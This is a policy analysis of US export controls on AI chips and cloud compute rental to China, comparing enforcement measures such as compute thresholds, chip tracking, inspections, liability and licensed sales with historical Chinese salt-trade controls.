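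The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an early indication of the rule's effects, based on unnamed sources. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Another developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

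People with an interest in the subject made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot's describes the worst case. Z.AI was already late because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Any delay to GLM-5.5 will therefore be a poor measure of the rule's effect.

Rental prices are slightly better evidence that Chinese customers mattered to the market. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have approached American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though one price over one month could have fallen for other reasons.

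The old gap also left officials and companies arguing about what had been legal. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and of using such chips in Thailand, probably for training. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports the accusation but states it as fact in the headline, although Moonshot had not responded. Acquiring the servers without a licence would have broken the rules, but it was much less clear at the time that using someone else's servers was illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable".

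### Earlier attempts to regulate the cloud

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers, similar to the checks banks make before opening an account. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and whoever stood behind them, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement rested largely on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not seem to have issued a final rule.

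BIS now requires similar checks for some licences to sell advanced chips. The recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list any remote users based in China, Russia or six other places, or with parent companies there. These checks bind only companies that buy chips under such a licence, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered the American cloud industry.

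The Biden administration made its second attempt in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It sorted the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, and countries under an arms embargo could get practically none. Most other countries each had a national allowance of 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, with larger amounts available to data-centre operators that met security conditions.

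The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cloud provider could be liable if it helped a foreign customer train such a model and the customer then exported the weights illegally. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask such customers about their plans.

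BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, the month most companies were due to start complying, but it remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the control on weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Counting operations

The November rule limits how much computing capacity a data centre may supply to particular customers. Compute licensing would instead apply to every customer's large uses, such as a training run above a certain size. The size of a run is easy to calculate:

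operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time in seconds

A reasonable assumption for a large training run is that chips operate at 40 percent of their top speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform 10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵, operations. The same assumptions give the time clusters of different sizes need to reach the two thresholds lawmakers have used most.

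| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 760 (the American rental threshold) | 13 months | 10.5 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 32,500 | 9 days | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already have most of the information for this calculation. On these assumptions, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours. A licensing authority could require providers to keep a running total for each customer, ask for a permit as the total approaches the limit, and cut off customers without one.

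No country appears to have a system in which cloud providers enforce limits on computing power. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess the model's dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and large developers to publish their safety plans. Developers don't need permission before training a model in either place, although the Commission can order a model off the market afterwards.

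China comes closer to licensing because it requires developers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer many AI services to the public. But this requirement applies to releasing a service and does not depend on how much compute went into the model.

The American rental rule requires a licence above a threshold of computing power, but only for customers tied to certain countries. It is much stricter than a limit of 10²⁶ operations would be, because a customer at the threshold would need a decade to reach that total.

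### Splitting, hiding and owning

If every provider had to report customers who pass 10²⁶ operations, a developer could avoid being reported by buying half of that from each of two providers, or by opening several accounts with one provider under different names. Know-your-customer checks are meant to catch the multiple accounts. Catching purchases split between providers would require the providers to send each customer's total to a common authority that could add them up.

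Splitting a training run across distant sites makes it slower and harder to manage, because the chips constantly exchange results. Google nevertheless reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Running a finished model requires little connection between sites, so a limit on total capacity is much easier to evade for a chatbot service than for a training run.

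Providers also see little of what customers do with the chips, and they usually promise not to look. A provider that counted only chip-hours would wrongly flag a customer running a popular chatbot on 10,000 H100s, who would use 70 million chip-hours in under ten months without training anything.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could identify the type of work a customer is running, such as large-scale training, and how much compute it uses, without reading the customer's code or data. Providers could infer this from information they mostly have already, such as the number of chips, the connections between them and the pattern of traffic. In their scheme, providers would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules against offenders. Heim and colleagues accept that protecting customers' privacy would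 be hard, and they consider international cooperation essential because customers could otherwise move to a provider abroad.

Training has since become harder to recognise. After a model has learned from text, developers now put it through a long second stage called reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. Much of the computing in that stage goes into producing the attempts, which looks from outside like running a finished model. This work is also easier to split up, because small groups of chips can do it separately.

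The proposal would work less well for companies that own their data centres. Google, Meta and Microsoft train models on their own machines, so they would have to report on themselves. A government could count their chips through the few firms that make them, but to find out how the chips were used, it would have to rely on those reports or send auditors. The largest developers would then face the weakest check, unless the law treated every large data centre as a provider.

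A rented data centre can have several companies between the chips and the user. According to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. Presumably YTL could see how much power the servers drew, while Speedmatrix knew who was paying for them. A rule that covered only the building's owner would miss the customer's identity.

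### Better algorithms as leakage

A compute limit can also fail when every provider obeys it and no chips are diverted. If developers find a way to train an equally capable model with less compute, they could do so without exceeding the limit.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth of models' abilities in recent years, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Claude models took. A regulator therefore could not have relied on public estimates to decide who was over a limit.

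*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. It would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 15 months. Training it in 90 days would take 32,500 H100s now, 5,400 in a year and 900 in two years.

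A government could lower the limit by a factor of six every year to keep up, but within two years it would be licensing work that hundreds of companies and universities could do on clusters small enough for many minor providers to host. It could then no longer enforce the rule through a few firms.

Z.AI's response to its delays shows why a shortage of compute can speed this up. In November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI has already offset part of its compute shortage. Families that found salt too expensive had no similar way to get the same iodine from much less salt.

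Heim had already addressed this objection in two papers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, points out that better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute, which tend to reach each new ability first. A limit would then leave time to prepare before others caught up. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, treats compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger.

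Kaplan's statement weakens the argument about filters more than the argument about time. A filter set at 10²⁶ would have missed some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026. The European law partly remedies this, since the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for the many experiments that lead to better algorithms. A limit on total capacity, like the one in the November rule, restricts these experiments, while a limit on single training runs does not. Both limits weaken over time, because if efficiency improves sixfold a year, 760 chips could do a year from now what about 4,600 do today. But a capacity limit is harder to avoid by training more efficiently.

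Some developers have begun discussing limits that don't depend on compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Laboratories would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but noted drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Cloud providers also could not enforce a loss limit, because they can count a customer's chip-hours but cannot see its loss.

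### Cloud providers and salt companies

Each provincial salt company handled every legal wholesale sale in its territory, but cloud providers compete with one another. A provider that turns away a Chinese customer may lose the business to a rival that checks less carefully. Chip sellers have the same problem, but it is worse among cloud providers because there are more of them and customers can switch quickly. Providers would mind a strict rule less if their rivals had to obey it too, which is an argument for one worldwide rule, like the November one, over separate national rules.

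Salt companies also needed to know less about their customers than cloud providers would. Every household was entitled to buy its salt, so sellers didn't have to ask who owned a customer's business. The November rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a chain of shell companies can hide that from a cloud provider as easily as from a chip seller.

A cloud provider keeps control of the chips it rents out, whereas a salt company lost control of a packet once a shop had sold it, and Nvidia loses control of a chip once it reaches China. If a provider discovers that it has been serving a forbidden customer, it can cut off access the same day. The customer keeps whatever it has already trained but can't do any more work on those chips. This is a reason to be wary of closing the rental market completely, because developers who cannot rent may turn to smuggled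 servers, which nobody can switch off.

BIS cannot send inspectors unannounced into a Malaysian data centre or a Taiwanese foundry, so its main threat is to withhold the next generation of chips. That should work on an operator who needs to keep buying from Nvidia, but one who already has enough chips, or expects to buy Huawei's next time, has much less to lose.

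## Which anti-smuggling measures from the salt trade could work for chips?

Congress is close to passing chip rules that resemble some of the salt bureaus' methods. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, and the House could vote on it the same week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century. This one includes language from three earlier chip bills (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips after export. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of those chips, and the MATCH Act would push allied governments to sell China less chip-making equipment.

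### Packets, test kits and location checks

When China modernised its salt plants in the 1990s, two of them received carton-packing machines so that shoppers could recognise iodised salt, the Center for Global Development reports. Researchers in Hubei also won a national award for a simple kit that estimated the iodine content of a salt sample. Goh says the kit made village surveys easier. Gangs learned to copy the packets, but plain salt still failed the iodine test.

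For chips, the equivalent of the test kit would check which chip a machine contains and where it is. Checking identity is easier, because each chip has a serial number, and Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also hold a secret key that can sign messages to confirm which chip sent them. The replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled people who were counting machines, but they could not have produced these signatures.

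A chip registry would list every chip with its owner and update the entry at each resale. If a chip turned up in the wrong place, investigators could go straight to the last registered owner. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, in effect a registry. The paperwork looks manageable, since Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and American states register more than twice that many new cars and light trucks every year. But owners could lie about where their chips are, so a registry needs an independent check on location.

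Timing signals can show the maximum distance to a chip, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip, and the chip's signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds later. The signal travelled both ways in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan island, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in a data centre on Hainan or the mainland. It is probably within 1,000 kilometres, since signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

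The random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance, and the signature shows which chip sent it. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, though it shows only where the key is, so the method depends on the hardware keeping its key secret. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network can make a nearby chip look distant. A chip that never goes online sends no reply, which is one reason to combine timing checks with a registry, so that the registered owner would have to explain the missing reply.

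Nvidia already has software that works partly this way. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres, but would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States on 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress. The tool is free and uses server data and signal delay to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Providers must join if they want official partner status, according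 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2026 and fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts or whether it applies to chips customers already own. A smuggler's customer in China will not install the software. The tool is useful mainly because it lets honest operators clear themselves, which leaves investigators with fewer places to search.

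The Chip Security Act would require some form of chip tracking but let the Commerce Department choose which. The options include inspections, company statements, and a "ping" that makes a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A department under pressure from exporters could settle for company statements, which would add little to the export papers that smugglers already falsify. The bill originally gave the department six months to impose the requirement, but the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives it a year.

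The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking duties "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia never put that in writing and has not confirmed the conversation, but it now requires customers to use a tool that measures signal delay, which supports his account. Results from 100,000 chips in cooperative data centres do not show whether the method still works when an owner is trying to defeat it.

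Tracking also worries legitimate buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or remote off switches. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, so it need not reveal anything about a customer's data or models. 快科技 also cautions against treating Fleet Intelligence as a satellite tracker or a remote off switch. But buyers have to trust the seller on this, and any new channel into a chip may contain a security flaw. Letting outsiders examine the software would partly address these concerns.

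Industry groups also fear losing sales to foreign competitors. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers could protect American technology without harming the chip industry by leaving such measures out of the defence bill. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to Congress that reliable verification would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report. These companies develop location-tracking technology, so they would profit from the law. The fear of losing sales looks exaggerated in the short run, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home and has few chips to offer Nvidia's customers abroad.

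### Inspections of shops and data centres

Goh reports that health officials made regular unannounced visits to salt plants, wholesalers and shops, in addition to the daily patrols in cities like Wuxi. The export-control equivalent is an end-use check, in which an official visits a buyer to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be and whether the buyer is using them as declared.

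Data centres suit this method better than salt shops did because there are far fewer of them, and an inspector doesn't have to see every chip. Nvidia could not account for about 50,000 (37 percent) of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported. If those chips were really gone and an inspector had picked ten serial numbers at random from the sales records and asked to see those chips running, the chance of finding all ten would have been about 1 percent (0.63^10). If only 1 percent of the chips were missing, however, the inspector would have to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss.

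This reasoning assumes that the operator cannot choose the sample or prepare for the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version of the bill calls only for "periodic" audits or inventories, and that an operator with enough warning can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the criticism is sound. Nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits for the same reason. Periodic audits can still be unannounced, so the Commerce Department could require surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules.

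BIS had only 25 officials abroad in mid-2026 and has asked for 65. If half of the 65 each visited one data centre a week for 45 weeks a year, they would make about 1,500 visits. There are probably hundreds, not thousands, of large AI data centres outside the United States and China, so that could be enough to visit each one more than once a year.

Paying for inspections is a smaller obstacle than the budget debates suggest. According to the Center for Global Development, the provincial government paid health officials to test salt in Hunan and Tianjin, while elsewhere the salt industry paid or shared the cost. If chip makers paid for inspections as the salt industry did, a fee of 51 dollars on each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would raise the whole 301 million dollars that the administration requested for BIS enforcement in 2027. That fee is small compared with the price of an AI chip, which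 is tens of thousands of dollars.

Access is the harder problem, because BIS needs a foreign government's consent to inspect. In China, American officials can make these checks only with the commerce ministry's cooperation, so the checks are a weak safeguard for chips that Washington licenses for sale there. Operators also worry that inspections would expose their customers' business. Inspectors could reduce that risk by checking only serial numbers and signatures, not what the chips are computing, but then they would learn nothing about who was renting the chips.

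Sellers can visit customers too, and Nvidia says it will keep making on-site checks after delivery. But its visit to a broker's 2,400 chips showed that a seller's engineers will catch smugglers only if the company sends them to look for smuggling.

### Liability, deposits and rewards

Goh advised governments with few inspectors to give the salt industry and its customers incentives to police one another. Chip sellers lack the salt companies' motive to hunt smugglers, but a government could try to create one.

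One measure is to make sellers liable for what happens to their chips. Under current rules, a seller that ships to a country where no licence is needed usually breaks the law only if it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, that the chips would go on to China. Nvidia's defence depends on this standard. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he conceded at the same hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

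Lawmakers who had questioned Nvidia's CEO in private accused him of "willful blindness" (AP, *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks*, 2026). A Republican senator demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company about Megaspeed (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). The argument over the letters shows the weakness of a rule that depends on what a company knew. Such a rule rewards the company for learning as little as possible, and investigators need years to prove what its managers knew.

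Congress could instead charge the seller a fixed amount for every diverted chip, even if the seller didn't know about the diversion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025. At $5,000 a chip, sellers would have owed $1.4 billion if all of them had been found, more than four times BIS's enforcement budget request for 2027. A charge that large would give sellers a reason to hire their own investigators. But they would pay only for chips that were found, so they might prefer that nobody look for them.

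Huang objects that no single company can stop smuggling, and he is partly right. Nvidia sells through server builders and distributors, and a flat charge would punish it for their lies as well as its own carelessness. Sellers would also protect themselves by refusing small or unfamiliar buyers in places like Malaysia, most of whom are probably honest. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. The board has also set up a committee to oversee export controls. Reporting to the board matters because, in the Super Micro case, a co-founder allegedly deceived the company's own compliance staff.

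The buyer would pay a deposit on each server and get it back in stages, as long as the chips kept proving that they were in an approved place. A smuggler would be certain to lose the deposit, whereas the government can collect a fine only if it catches the smuggler and the smuggler has money. At Leslie Zhou's prices, a smuggler kept about $171,000 per server after carrying costs, so a deposit of that size would have removed the profit even if nobody was investigating. At the prices of the dealer known as Mike, $45,000 would have been enough.

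Honest buyers would bear the cost of tying up the deposit. If they borrow at 8 percent, a deposit of 45,000 dollars on a 300,000-dollar server costs 3,600 dollars a year, or 1.2 percent of the price. At the same rate, a deposit of 171,000 dollars on a 200,000-dollar server costs almost 7 percent of the price a year, which would drive many small data centres out of the market. Smugglers could also pass part of the loss on to Chinese buyers who badly want the chips. No American export rule appears to require such a deposit, and one could not work without reliable location checks, because a smuggler who could fake a chip's location would get the money back.

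Rewards for informants, like those Shenzhen paid, are the salt measure that could be applied to chips most directly. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the fines. On Applied Materials' fine of 252 million dollars, that would be 25 to 76 million dollars. The bill is separate from the three chip bills in the defence package.

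Such rewards could matter more for chips than they did for salt. Both the buyer and the seller of a smuggled server want the deal, so the most likely witnesses are employees, drivers and warehouse staff. The alleged scheme with thousands of replica servers must have needed many workers. But informants would get nothing from a share of the fine if the smuggler is a shell company without assets, so the government would also have to pay rewards out of seized goods. A 10 percent reward on the $50 million worth of chips seized in Operation Gatekeeper would have been $5 million. BIS would also need more staff to follow up the extra tips, since each of its enforcement officers already has 26 open cases.

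### Legal sales of older chips

Goh wanted the salt corporation to even out prices between provinces, but export controls deliberately create a price gap by making chips scarce in China. Washington can narrow the gap by licensing sales of weaker or older chips, though its policy on such sales has changed repeatedly.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia takes a charge of 4.5 billion dollars. |
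| August 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying it. |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider H200 licences case by case. |
| December 2026 | The defence bill would ban exports of the newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. |

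The January 2026 rule also capped each product's shipments to China at half of what the seller supplied to American customers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the defence bill would leave the H200 policy as it is. Beijing has set up its own barriers because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Both governments therefore only partly permit licensed sales, and Nvidia has told investors that it expects no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (The Straits Times, 2026).

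If the sales did happen, they could cut smugglers' profits sharply. Suppose Chinese buyers could legally buy the kind of server that Zhou sold, and the seller passed the government's entire 25 percent share on to them. A 200,000-dollar server would then cost them 267,000 dollars. A smuggler who had to match that price would keep about 40,000 dollars instead of 171,000. Smuggling would stop being profitable at a 15 percent chance of seizure instead of 41 percent, or at 5 percent instead of 14 percent if the smuggler also faced the maximum fine.

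Huang defends sales abroad by arguing that the world's AI systems should run on American technology. The argument for selling to China in particular is that its developers would otherwise use Huawei's software and help improve it. Licensed buyers are also easier to watch than black-market ones, because Washington at least knows who they are.

Opponents think China should not have the computing power at any price. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of raising Nvidia's profits for years by putting national security at risk. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Trump, who approved the H200 sales, says he does not want China to have Blackwell chips.

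Much of the disagreement is about whether licensed chips would replace smuggled ones or add to them. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so 660,000 licensed H200s would equal Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled through 2025. If they replaced smuggled chips one for one, China would have no more computing power than before, and Washington would have better records. If smuggling continued, China would gain 660,000 H100 equivalents, three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026.

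There is some evidence that legal sales reduce smuggling, since Epoch AI links the growth of smuggling in 2025 to the H20 licence requirement. But Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so Chinese buyers would probably take most legal chips in addition to whatever they could smuggle. Smugglers have also moved to Blackwell models, and legal sales of the H200 would leave the price gap on those mostly intact. In the 1830s Tao Zhu's reform drew Huaibei's smugglers into legal trade by opening the market to almost any merchant, but it offered them the same salt they had been smuggling, which is more attractive than an offer of last generation's chips.

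Cheaper legal supply of iodised salt was close to a pure gain for a health ministry, because it did not matter who sold families their salt. Licensed chip sales, however, also give China computing power that export controls are meant to deny it. Less smuggling would therefore mean little on its own, and the case for licensing has to rest on how it affects Huawei and what Washington learns about the buyers.

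### Chips just below the limit

American officials have been closing gaps in the chip rules since 2022, much as Shanghai did when it required a licence for industrial salt.

The first limits, in October 2022, depended on how much arithmetic a chip could do and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China for a year. BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023 to catch both. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 on total processing performance, just under a limit of 2,400 and less than a sixth of the H100's score. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, and memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model, so its score greatly understated how useful it was. In April 2025, Washington required a licence for any chip that matched the H20's memory or data-exchange speeds.

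Each added measure makes the limit harder to design around, but it also catches more products that people buy for other reasons. The 2023 limits covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Nvidia responded with a version for China that had 11 percent fewer processing cores. Gamers got a slightly slower card, and anyone using the cards for AI could make up the difference by buying a few more. The foundry rule of November 2026 extends further, to chips for phones and televisions.

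A limit on quantity could spare more of these users. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has abandoned, let a customer in most countries buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year outside its country's allowance. A university or small company would rarely need more, while a developer of leading models would need many times that number. However, a large buyer can get around the limit by splitting its order among shell companies.

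Sellers could instead try to make the exempt product useless for the forbidden purpose, much as distillers make industrial alcohol undrinkable. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 by limiting how well some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, but miners had defeated the limit by mid-2022. A Chinese AI laboratory would have much more to gain per card than the miners did, so a software limit on a cheap chip would probably not last long against determined buyers. Leaving the capability out of the silicon is more secure, but it also denies the capability to customers who use it lawfully.

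Rented chips are the newest exempt category, because the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. If the department lowered the threshold to 100 H100s, the rule would cover clusters too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Providers would have to trace the ownership of many more small customers, including start-ups and university groups that don't worry regulators.
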